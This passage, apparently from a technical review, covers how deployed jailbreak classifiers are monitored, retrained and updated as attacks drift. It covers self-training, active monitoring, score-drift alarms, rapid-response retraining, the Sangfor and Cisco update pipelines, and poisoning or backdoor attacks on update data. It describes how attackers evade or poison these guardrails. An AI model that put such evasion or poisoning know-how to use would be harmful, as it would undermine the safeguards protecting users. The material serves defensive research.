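| One month | weekly | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One month | weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | weekly | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
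| One week | weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

When the detector started with a month of labelled data, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on perfect ones. At the strictest threshold, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%. With only a week of labelled data, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, and at 1% it did worse than a detector that was never retrained.

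A crude model helps explain both results. In it, jailbreaks lie along a line, and a detector recognises any jailbreak within 10 units of those in its training data. New jailbreaks appear 3 units further along each week. Without retraining, the detector starts missing them in the fourth week, when they are 12 units away. With weekly retraining, new jailbreaks are only 3 units past its latest training examples, so it labels them correctly and, after training on them, can recognise the next week's. With monthly retraining, it misses the fourth week's jailbreaks, then trains on them as examples of harmless prompts.

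If someone invents a jailbreak 15 units away, even the weekly detector misses it, and every copy is added to the training set labelled as harmless. The next detector is more confident in the mistake than the last. Self-training can't correct this error because its only evidence about the new jailbreak is its own wrong label. No such jump occurred in the 2023 data. The detector's confidence in each day's hardest jailbreak fell gradually, and Piet and colleagues attribute their result to this slow drift. More labelled data at the start lets the detector catch more distant jailbreaks, which fits their finding that monthly retraining was as good as weekly in the final month when the detector had started with a full month of labels.

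Attempts to make self-training use less compute mostly made it ineffective. When the team retrained only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about, the share of jailbreaks it missed at a 1% false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly worse than with no retraining. The detector's own labels are least reliable on those texts, and without the easy examples there was little to outweigh the wrong labels. OpenAI's moderation team also selected texts its classifier was unsure about, but had people label them. A model a third of the size missed 5.4% of jailbreaks when retrained on its own labels and 0.3% when retrained on correct ones, so it could learn the new jailbreaks but couldn't label them accurately enough to train itself.

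Another reason for caution is that jailbreaks made up about a sixth of the prompts in the test. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would correctly label nearly 3,900 jailbreaks and wrongly label about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, so almost all the "jailbreak" examples it trains on would be right. In the invented service, with its 100 harmful exchanges a day, the same detector would produce about 10,000 wrong "jailbreak" labels a day and 100 right ones. General-purpose jailbreaks are presumably more common than that in ordinary traffic, but an operator who used the method for a rare kind of misuse would be training the classifier mainly on its own false positives. Earlier experiments with self-trained spam filters had an advantage here because spam is a large part of all mail.

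### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

To deal with the sudden jump, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring. A universal jailbreak has to work with many different harmful requests, so the system tests for this directly and ignores what the jailbreak looks like.

The system starts with exchanges in which a moderation tool flags the model's answer as harmful. A language model then separates the user's harmful request from the rest of the prompt, correctly about 95% of the time. The system replaces that request with ten other harmful requests, one at a time, and sends each new prompt to a small test model that normally refuses all ten requests. If the test model's answers contain at least five different types of harm, such as violence or self-harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

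Counting types of harm instead of harmful answers keeps repeated answers from raising the count. With long prompts, the test model sometimes ignores the substituted request and answers the original one again. This can produce ten harmful answers of the same type, which count as one.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, which matters less, since an attempt the model refused did no harm. The self-trained detector caught 99.8% at the same false positive rate, so on familiar jailbreaks active monitoring is clearly worse. Its value showed when the team tried two automated attack methods that appear nowhere in the dataset:

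| Unfamiliar attack | Prompts | Successful attacks caught by active monitoring | Successful attacks caught by the self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1,600 | 51% | 10% |
| Method 2 | 1,200 | 79% | 14% |

These figures confirm that self-training taught the detector to recognise one family of jailbreaks as that family changed, but not jailbreaks in general. Active monitoring still missed half of the successful attacks that used one method, mostly because it failed to separate the request from the rest of the prompt.

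The two systems also make different mistakes on the familiar data. Of the jailbreaks the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. Blocking anything that either system flagged raised the catch rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

A false positive rate of 1% would mean 100,000 wrong flags a day in the hypothetical service. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to show analysts possible new threats rather than to retrain the detector automatically. Some of the false positives were ordinary prompts whose answers contained words like "wound". Others were plainly harmful requests that contained no jailbreak but that the poorly aligned test model answered. An analyst would probably want to see those requests anyway.

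Active monitoring also can't act until a jailbreak has succeeded at least once, so, like any fast update, it mainly protects against copies of that jailbreak. The moderation tool must detect the harm, and the jailbreak must also work on the small test model. An operator might hesitate to keep a stock of weapons questions and run a model that answers them.

Piet and colleagues restricted the study to universal jailbreaks that were written by hand and work in a single message. Attacks spread over a conversation, or built for one particular request, may drift at a different speed. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. This is a large assumption for self-training, because attackers who know about the retraining also know that their traffic becomes training data. The 0.3% therefore describes how the detector did as public jailbreaks changed during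 2023, not how the method would do against someone trying to defeat it.

### An alarm on the scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that uses only the classifier's scores, which are available whether or not anyone knows the right label. It compares the most recent scores with a fixed reference sample from a time when the classifier was working normally. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the alarm measures the largest gap between the two samples,

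D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

D is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of whether two samples come from the same distribution. To set the alarm threshold for D, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima.

Here is a small example with invented scores, samples of ten and an alarm level of 0.55. The reference scores are

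0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12, 0.30

and the ten most recent scores, oldest first, are

0.02, 0.11, 0.05, 0.18, 0.03, 0.25, 0.14, 0.31, 0.22, 0.40.

Eight of the reference scores but only three of the recent ones are at or below 0.1. The gap at x = 0.1 is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the largest at any x, so D = 0.5 and the alarm does not go off. The next exchange scores 0.35, and the oldest score, 0.02, drops out of the window. Only two of the ten recent scores are now at or below 0.1, so D rises to 0.6 and the alarm goes off. A classifier that blocks exchanges scoring above 0.5 would have blocked none of these.

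Leong tested the alarm with four classifiers: two small ones and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five sets of mostly harmful prompts. With 20 random seeds and windows of 100 or 200 scores, this made 800 tests. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts, ranging from about 24 to about 94 depending on the classifier and prompt set, so an operator with several classifiers would have to tune an alarm for each.

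The alarm eventually went off in all 800 tests, and the only failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. Depending on the classifier, between 2% and 9.5% of the unchanged 500-prompt streams set it off. That rate is tolerable in an experiment, but the invented service handles 20,000 batches of 500 exchanges a day, so using the alarm in this form would produce at least 400 false alarms daily. A large operator would need far bigger windows or much stricter levels.

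The test was also easy in one respect, because nearly all the traffic changed from harmless to harmful at once. Leong notes that it measures how well the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. When the change was spread over 200 prompts, the detection delay for one classifier and one prompt set grew to 210 prompts. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, the alarm caught the change at least 80% of the time only once the new prompts made up 20% of the stream.

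### Why the alarm needs a person to interpret it

Suppose a share π of the traffic is harmful. The distribution of all scores, which is the only thing the alarm measures, is a mixture:

p(score) = π × p(score | harmful) + (1 − π) × p(score | harmless).

The left-hand side changes if π or either distribution on the right changes, and the alarm can't show which of them did. The higher scores in the small example could come from a new jailbreak that lowers the scores of harmful requests to 0.3, or from students back at university asking about toxicology. D is 0.6 in either case, and a better statistic wouldn't help because the scores are the same.

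In one of Leong's five prompt sets, the test software cut off long prompts and accidentally removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. The classifiers scored only the harmless text that remained in those examples, but the alarm still went off within 25 to 47 prompts on average, correctly detecting that the traffic had changed.

A change in the mix of harmless traffic can be enough to raise the false alarm rate. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mix that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%, but an operator would have to repeat this whenever the mix changed.

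Technical faults can change the scores too. Some operators use a reasoning model as the classifier and limit its output to save money. Leong gave three such models a limit of 16 tokens, or word fragments, and all three used it up on hidden reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. If the software treats an empty reply as "safe", every harmful request passes. With a limit of 500 tokens, the same models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. One of them, o3, needed about two and a half times as many tokens to return scores for half of the attack prompts as for half of the simple harmless ones. A limit tested only on ordinary prompts could therefore fail on attacks. Operators should count missing scores separately before looking for drift in the rest.

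A silent alarm is no easier to interpret, because the test can miss a change in a small share of the traffic. If a share ε changes and the rest stays the same, the new distribution is (1 − ε)F + εG, where F is the old distribution and G is the distribution of the changed part. The new distribution differs from F by ε|G − F|, which is at most ε. In the invented service, harmful exchanges are one in 100,000, so even if all of them went from the lowest possible score to the highest, D would rise by at most 0.00001. By the usual formula for this test, chance alone produces a D of up to about 1.36/√n in a sample of n scores, so the operator would need about 18 billion exchanges, or five years of traffic, to notice the change.

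Other statistics are more sensitive to small changes. CUSUM, for example, adds up small deviations over time, and in Leong's simulation it detected a change affecting 4% of the stream after about 930 prompts. But on the mixed harmless traffic, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms on practically every stream, while another run of nominally the same experiment was barely affected. Leong could not reconcile the two results. Even 4% is probably thousands of times the share of traffic that involves severe misuse. An operator could count only the highest scores, or monitor one account at a time, so that a few harmful requests make up a larger part of the sample.

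Some attacks lower the score so far that the exchange looks normal. Leong streamed 22 prompts that their authors had optimised against one of the small classifiers, and the alarm on that classifier's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier helps because an attack aimed at one model often doesn't fool another. Unusually large disagreement with Llama Guard exposed 37 of the 49 attack prompts that the first classifier passed, and disagreement with the other small classifier exposed 46. An attacker who can examine both classifiers can aim at both. In a test of this on 20 prompts, 11 ended up with a safe score from both classifiers, though some of those already had a safe score from one of them before the attack.

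### Noticing an attack method that is new

An alarm could be more specific if it started from traffic the operator already knows is hostile. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) test whether any known attack method can explain a stream of attack prompts. A switch between known methods would change the scores but should not set off the alarm.

The detector reads the guarded model's internal activations, as a probe does. It holds a set of example prompts for each known jailbreak method and measures how far each new prompt lies from that set. It then converts the distance into a p-value, which is roughly the share of the examples that lie at least as far out. If 4 of 99 examples lie at least as far out as the new prompt, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The evidence that the prompt did not come from that method is then −ln 0.05, or about 3. Prompts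 that do come from the method score about 1 on average.

The detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each known method and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits those prompts best. The alarm goes off if this lowest average is above a fixed threshold three times in a row. In the main experiment the threshold was about 2.56, the average that ten prompts with p-values near 0.08 would produce. The three-in-a-row rule prevents many chance alarms, so the operator can set a lower threshold.

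Qian and colleagues compared this window rule with a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. They used eleven attack methods and four older open models, and treated one method at a time as unknown. In streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to the unknown method halfway through, the window rule detected the switch 45.8% of the time and the cumulative detector 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on the 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. On shorter streams, with 40 prompts before the switch and 40 after, the average delay when a switch was detected was about 9 prompts for the window rule and about 12 for the cumulative detector.

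With its longer memory, the cumulative detector can pick up evidence too weak to show in ten prompts, but it also accumulates evidence that arises by chance. In a separate test with fixed alarm levels, it raised false alarms in none of the 40-prompt streams but in 14.8% of the 1,000-prompt streams. The window rule's false alarm rate rose only to 1%. An operator who runs a cumulative detector for months would have to reset it from time to time or use the window rule instead.

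Both detectors find a new jailbreak method more easily when it differs more from the known ones. Across the eleven methods, the window rule's detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known method. Self-training works best on new jailbreaks that resemble old ones, so the two approaches could complement each other, though nobody seems to have tested them together.

Qian and colleagues also replayed saved attacks to measure how much alarms would improve two existing guardrails. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to stricter review. The first guardrail alone stopped 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, compared with 47.1% when combined with the window rule and 49.7% with the cumulative detector. The second guardrail stopped 30.4% alone, 37.4% with the window rule and 40.0% with the cumulative detector. The alarms sent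 an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts in those streams to review, which stopped between five and eight additional attacks per hundred extra reviews. These gains assume that the review always prevents the harmful answer.

All of these streams contained only attack prompts. In deployment, something else has to pick out the attacks first, and a jailbreak that the existing classifier misses may never enter the stream. Live traffic also mixes prompts from many attackers. When known methods alternated every five prompts, the window rule raised a false alarm on 61% of streams, because a window containing two known methods didn't match either one alone. Running the alarm separately for each account would avoid some of this mixing, at least for accounts that send enough prompts.

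### Setting the threshold again

How well an alarm level or a blocking threshold works depends on the traffic used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues used curated instructions to set thresholds for five detectors on four models, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. On prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded that rate, so the problem was not limited to the detector described earlier. A larger calibration set would not have solved it, since 200 prompts from real users gave a lower false positive rate than 200 curated ones. Thresholds also carried over better between two collections of real prompts than from curated prompts to real ones. Curated instructions are tidy and plainly harmless, so they get low scores, and a threshold just above those scores flags many messy but harmless prompts.

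After its threshold is reset on real prompts, a detector can miss almost all of one attack family even if it usually scores those attacks above harmless prompts. On one model, the detector described earlier scored a random prompt from one attack family above a random harmless prompt 91.8% of the time, but it caught only 0.2% of that family at the corrected 5% threshold. Nearly all of those attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the top 5%, where the threshold now was. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the detectors that read the model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over twelve families. Even a 1% false positive rate is twenty times the rate Anthropic measured for its newer classifier system on live traffic.

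Tehabsim and colleagues closed such a gap on one model by changing the detector's reference prompts. The detector compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, and when they replaced 200 of these with prompts resembling the missed family, the share of that family caught rose from 0.2% to 100%. The average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, the same change lowered the catch rate for the family it was meant to help, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who patches a classifier after a new attack therefore has to test it again on the old ones, family by family, at the threshold used in deployment.

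Leong tried to make the adjustment automatic with conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's score into a set of plausible labels. It first measures the classifier's error on examples with known labels, defined as 1 minus the score the classifier gave the correct label. It then sets a cutoff so that about 90% of these errors are at or below it. For a new prompt, the method keeps every label whose error would be within the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7 and the classifier gives a prompt a 0.9 chance of being harmful. The error would be 0.1 for "harmful" and 0.9 for "harmless", so the method keeps only "harmful". If the classifier gives a 0.6 chance instead, the errors would be 0.4 and 0.6, so the method keeps both labels and the system abstains. In practice, abstaining could mean running a slower check.

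If new prompts resemble the old examples, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. After drift, this guarantee no longer holds. The usual remedy is to weight each old example by how common similar prompts are in the new traffic relative to the old. Leong estimated the weights with a simple model that learns to tell old prompts from new ones, and kept them between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the remedy failed without any error message. The classifiers represent each prompt with between 768 and 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred prompts the simple model could separate old from new perfectly. It rated every old example as unlike the new traffic, and all 300 got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the cutoff almost where it was. A common check on such weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 30²/3 = 300, the maximum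 possible. A high value is normally a good sign, but here it was high because the weights were all equal and no adjustment had taken place.

Compressing the representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised the share of sets containing the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this improvement on only one of the prompt sets, a collection of public jailbreaks. All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the results are weak evidence about the smaller changes an operator would usually face.

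Any automatic reset after an alarm also carries the same risk that spoiled self-training after a sudden jump. If a new attack set off the alarm, a reference sample from the latest traffic will contain that attack, and after the reset the alarm will treat it as normal. Someone should therefore read a sample of the traffic before the reset. In the small example, the gap was widest around a score of 0.1, so the reviewer should start with recent exchanges that scored above that. If these are toxicology homework, a new threshold may be enough. If they are jailbreaks, the reviewer has the first correctly labelled examples for retraining the classifier.

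## Guardrails that are updated automatically in production

Reviewers who confirm a new jailbreak may have only a handful of examples, too few to train a classifier in the usual way. Since late 2024, researchers and companies have used language models to write more. Some companies now automate most of the work between confirming a threat and releasing an updated guardrail (a safety classifier and the software that blocks what it flags).

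### From one example to a thousand

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release. They proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and blocking similar ones as soon as one example is found. In their method, a language model summarises the example's strategy and writes variants of it for other harmful requests. The operator then retrains the guardrail classifier on these variants mixed with harmless prompts.

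To test this, they applied six jailbreak methods to three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The defence was allowed to see examples only from the first set. The second set tested the same methods on new requests, and the third tested modified versions of the methods, which an attacker might try once the originals stopped working. They also counted refusals of harmless WildChat prompts. The guarded models were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2.

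With one example of each method and 1,000 attempts at writing variants, retraining cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for familiar methods and more than 15 for modified ones. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after retraining to keep the refusal rate unchanged, so the improvement did not come from blocking more. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, so the classifier had partly learned what prompts in that collection look like.

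Most of the benefit came from the number of variants. When the team trained on copies of the single example, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full set of variants. A better generating model helped less. Across models of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones. The method worked even though the generating model often failed to write faithful variants.

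Anthropic had adopted the method by May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a new classifier on variants of the earlier half. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the prompts by date tests drift better than using modified attacks that the researchers designed themselves, although both halves came from the same red-teaming data. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one to two hours to evaluate, but deployment could take days. The false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably fix this by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

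Peng and colleagues warned that even a fast update comes too late when a single answer can cause great harm. Anthropic assumed, while admitting it was unsure, that a non-expert building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so closing a jailbreak within days would interrupt the project. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.

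Peng and colleagues also assumed that someone would find the first example. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step with *AdaptiveGuard*, a guardrail that measures how far a prompt lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. If the prompt is too far from both, the guardrail treats it as a new kind of attack and updates a small part of its own weights. It detected 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks in their tests and typically needed two update steps to reach its best performance against a new one, though the slowest case took 38. However, a harmful request in ordinary language may be too close to these averages to trigger an update.

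### One update at Sangfor, step by step

Since April 2026, the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies has used a mostly automatic system as the main way to update its commercial guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its first six published updates, which took the guardrail from v0 to v6. The guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels each request, or each request with its answer, as harmful or harmless and gives a reason. The fourth update dealt with requests for help with gambling, which the guardrail had never learned to block.

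Gaps like this usually come to light through customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting past the guardrail. Sangfor also searches for them automatically. It turns each conversation x into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar conversations in the training data, and computes

novelty(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over those ten.

The system keeps conversations whose novelty scores are above the 99th percentile of scores in the training data. About one in a hundred familiar conversations would also pass that threshold, so the system groups similar conversations and alerts the security team only when a group reaches 30. Someone then decides whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise. Waiting for 30 similar conversations is reasonable if they are about gambling, but not if users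 are seeking help with a weapon.

The team confirms the threat and writes an evidence package with at least 30 examples and a description of the boundary between harmful and harmless text. For gambling, text that coaches or encourages betting is harmful, while text that analyses gambling for regulators or discourages it is not. Three software agents, each built on language models, then carry out the remaining steps.

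The first agent writes about 4,000 training examples in Chinese and English, half of them harmful and half harmless. All the harmless ones are close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as a question about how banks detect illegal money flows. With ordinary harmless examples, the guardrail could score well by blocking every mention of betting. For a new jailbreak technique, the agent instead rewrites stored requests in the new form, both harmful and harmless, so the guardrail doesn't learn that the form itself is harmful.

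The second agent turns the team's description into detailed judging rules, checks every label against them and sends bad examples back. It then runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each remaining example. An example is hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if the guardrail's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The agent keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones. For whichever class the guardrail handles worse, harmful or harmless, it adds one easy example for every four hard ones. For the other class, it adds one for every two. If 1,500 harmful and 500 harmless examples are hard, the agent adds 375 easy harmful and 250 easy harmless examples, for a total of 2,625.

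In the gambling update, 2,080 of the 4,000 examples were hard, and the final training set had 2,740. Training on the hard examples alone gave a false positive rate of 8.8%, compared with 1.5% for the final set and 2.0% for all 4,000 examples. The test had 399 harmless prompts, so the last two rates amount to six and eight false positives. The selection therefore mainly saves training time, with little sign that it produces a better guardrail than training on every example.

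The third agent trains a new model from scratch, meaning from the same base model each time, on all the data kept so far. It then scores the result with F1, a measure that counts both misses and false positives:

F1 = 100 × 2 × (correct flags) / (2 × correct flags + false flags + misses).

On the gambling test, v0 had flagged 152 of 357 harmful prompts and 71 of 399 harmless ones, for an F1 of about 52. The updated guardrail flagged 353 harmful prompts and 6 harmless ones, for an F1 of about 99. The agent follows a fixed rule:

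| F1 on the new threat | Largest loss on any earlier threat | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | any | Generate new data |
| 95 or more | 5 points or less | Release |
| Anything else | any | Repair with reinforcement learning, then test again |

If the model fails a second time, the agent hands the threat to the security team. The gambling update passed at the first attempt because it lost at most 0.3 points on any earlier threat. A typical update takes about 16 hours, including two hours of human work, or about 24 hours if it needs the repair stage. The team used to take 40 to 90 hours to do an update by hand. These figures exclude the time a threat was getting through before anyone noticed it.

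### Seven versions and six threats

The six threats were three jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content. These are the F1 scores on each:

| Threat | v0 | Just before its own update | Just after | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about which country a place belongs to | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
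| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Once the guardrail had learned a threat, its score on that threat never fell more than 1.5 points below its best. Each update did little to improve its scores on later threats, so the guardrail was learning specific threats rather than becoming more sensitive to threats in general. Ming and colleagues repeated all the updates with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and saw the same pattern.

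They published false positive rates for only two of the six threats. On the second jailbreak technique, v0 caught 97.4% of the attacks but also flagged 430 of 643 harmless prompts. The updated guardrail caught 97.7% of the attacks and flagged 11 of the harmless prompts, so this update mainly stopped the guardrail from blocking harmless prompts. False positive rates on live traffic are presumably much lower, because many of the harmless test prompts are difficult cases.

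A retrained classifier can also get worse at something it used to do well, which is called a regression. On six public test sets of general harmful content, v6 scored higher than v0 on five and 0.2 points lower on the other. But the gambling update had lowered the score on one of the six from 77.8 to 73.8. The release rule did not block that update because the rule covers only earlier threats. In the fifth update, the repair stage raised the score on the threat it was repairing from 93.5 to 98.4, but lowered the score on the third jailbreak technique, which the classifier had not yet been trained against, from 73.2 to 68.7.

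Ming and colleagues also recreated a published attack for each jailbreak technique, to check that the guardrail hadn't just learned the style of Sangfor's own traffic. On the three resulting test sets, v6 had F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so there can be no false positives, and F1 overstates the share of attacks caught. The score of 92.4 means that v6 caught about 86% of the attacks. An open guardrail with 0.6 billion parameters and no updates scored 97.8 on the second set, slightly higher than v6.

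The guardrail by Yang and colleagues did reasonably well on the jailbreak techniques but scored only 18.8 on the false claims about territory. Its novelty detector never flagged those claims or the dangerous safety advice, because the prompts looked ordinary. None of the eight open guardrails that Ming and colleagues tested without updates scored above 28 on the territorial claims. That comparison is a little unfair, since Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates, and other developers may never have meant to block such claims.

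Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of the 15 new threats Sangfor had to add. The other failed twice and went to the security team, because the models that generate training data do so poorly in the languages it involved. The system works only on single requests and single exchanges, so people still have to handle attacks spread over a conversation. None of the six published threats concerned biological weapons or cyberattacks, where examples are scarcer and the boundary is harder for a language model to judge.

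### Testing an update before it blocks anything

Sangfor's rule compares test scores, but an update can pass every test and still disrupt customers. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology company Cisco releases updates to its guardrails, but gives no figures for how well the procedure works.

Cisco has a fast way and a slow way to update its guardrail. In the fast one, analysts write signatures, which are text patterns that match known attacks. They run the new signatures over every prompt in the company's database and inspect each result that differs from the previous set's. Then they test the whole guardrail in a staging environment and release it gradually. Signatures have predictable effects but are easy to evade. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, text patterns worked well on attacks like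 the reported one but lost much more of their effect on modified versions than a retrained classifier did. Signatures are therefore useful as a stopgap while the slow method produces a new model, which takes days to weeks.

Cisco's engineers release each new version alongside the old one and never edit a running version. The new version runs first in a test environment and then as a shadow deployment, where it scores live traffic but only the old version blocks anything. At the release gate, the engineers compare the two versions' false positive rates, the share of attacks each catches, and how much traffic each flags overall.

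Here is an invented gate for a classifier that someone has retrained to stop a new jailbreak:

| Test | Live version | Retrained version | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New jailbreak, 500 prompts | 60 caught (12%) | 480 caught (96%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| An older jailbreak, 500 prompts | 485 caught (97%) | 440 caught (88%) | Lose no more than 2 points | Fail |
| Eight other jailbreaks, 4,000 prompts | 3,840 caught (96%) | 3,840 caught (96%) | Lose no more than 2 points on any | Pass |
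| Harmless, 20,000 prompts | 10 flagged (0.05%) | 12 flagged (0.06%) | No more than 0.07% | Pass |

The gate rejects the update because the retrained classifier misses 45 more of the old attacks. If the operator had pooled all the jailbreaks into one test, the share caught would have risen from 87.7% to 95.2% and the update would have looked like a clear success. The old version stays live, and the operator can add a signature for the new jailbreak in the meantime. Engineers then examine the old attacks that the new version misses, add similar examples to the training data and retrain.

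A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. Under Sangfor's limit of five points, five updates in a row could each lose four points on the same old threat and still pass, for a total loss of 20 points. Sangfor's scores show no such decline, but an operator can prevent one by comparing each update with the best score any version has achieved.

Wrong labels can distort this comparison, as they can with spam filters. If 20 of the 20,000 "harmless" test prompts are really harmful, a perfect classifier would flag those 20, be given a false positive rate of 0.1%, and fail. Swanda and colleagues therefore say the error rate in the harmless labels must be lower than the false positive rate the operator wants.

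The test on harmless exchanges in the example is also too small to show whether false positives have increased, since the difference between 10 and 12 flags could easily be chance. A shadow deployment would settle this within a day. In the hypothetical service, 10 million daily exchanges would produce about 5,000 flags from the old version and 6,000 from the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. A shadow deployment still can't reveal attacks that both versions miss. It also can't show how attackers will react to the new version, because that version hasn't blocked anyone yet.

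After the shadow test, Cisco moves customers to the new version in stages. The old version keeps running, so engineers can roll back by sending traffic to it again if something goes wrong. A rollback reopens any gap the update had closed, which is another reason to keep a signature in place for a while. Customers who haven't moved yet also need that signature.

### How automatic updates can make a guardrail worse

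A classifier trained only on the newest attacks can stop detecting older ones, as happened to the spam filters that Dalvi and colleagues retrained on one round of mail at a time. Sangfor avoids this by training each version on all the data it has kept. This adds little training work so far, since the training set for v0 had about 200,000 records and each update adds between 2,000 and 2,800. Yang and colleagues change only a small part of the model's weights, which also limits the loss of older detections and can be faster. But when Ming and colleagues gave Yang's guardrail all the data Sangfor had generated for the four threats it did react to, it still scored lower than Sangfor's own guardrail.

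An update can also fit the reported example too closely. If the same model generated both the training and test prompts, the operator won't notice this, because both sets will share that model's patterns. Sangfor tests on real traffic and keeps the examples in the evidence package out of the test set. A classifier can also learn the subject of an attack instead of the harm, which may be why Anthropic's update flagged more harmless biology questions. Harmless examples near the boundary, like Sangfor's, directly address this problem.

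Weekly self-training reinforced some of the classifier's errors, because every jailbreak that the classifier missed went back into the training data as a harmless prompt. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead uses its output check to catch jailbreaks that its input check missed, and stores those prompts as candidates for its database of known attacks. It cannot find attacks in its own traffic that both checks miss, but it also searches public datasets for new jailbreaks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly.

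Sangfor doesn't let the deployed guardrail choose the labels, so it avoids the simplest version of this problem. But its generating and validating agents share one description from the security team. If the team draws the boundary in the wrong place, the agents will agree on thousands of wrong labels. After retraining, similar conversations will also get low novelty scores, so the system will stop flagging them to the team. Someone who didn't write the description should therefore check a sample of the new labels.

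Attackers can exploit automatic updates because some of the training data is derived from prompts they wrote. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) showed that corrupting 1% of the update data can make a retrained classifier flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of a set of harmful ones. Adding clean data may not help. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali et al., 2026) found that, however large the training set is, a small, fixed number of poisoned examples can create a backdoor, a weakness that only the attacker knows how to trigger.

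A release gate can easily miss both kinds of damage. Suppose the attacker targets harmless questions on a subject that makes up one exchange in 100,000. The hypothetical service would get at most 100 extra false flags a day on top of about 5,000, too few for the update to fail a test of the overall false-flag rate. Sorting the shadow deployment's new flags by subject would make the extra ones much easier to see. A backdoor is harder to find because the classifier behaves normally on every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

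Huang and colleagues tested two defences. The first, a language model that screened incoming examples, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second, replacing the generating model with one trained to resist manipulation, worked better and cut the false positive rate on one targeted subject from 98% to zero. The researchers expect more determined attackers to get past it, however. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of every update, partly to make poisoning harder. This takes about two hours each time, and it helps against poisoning only if that person can recognise a poisoned example among genuine attacks.

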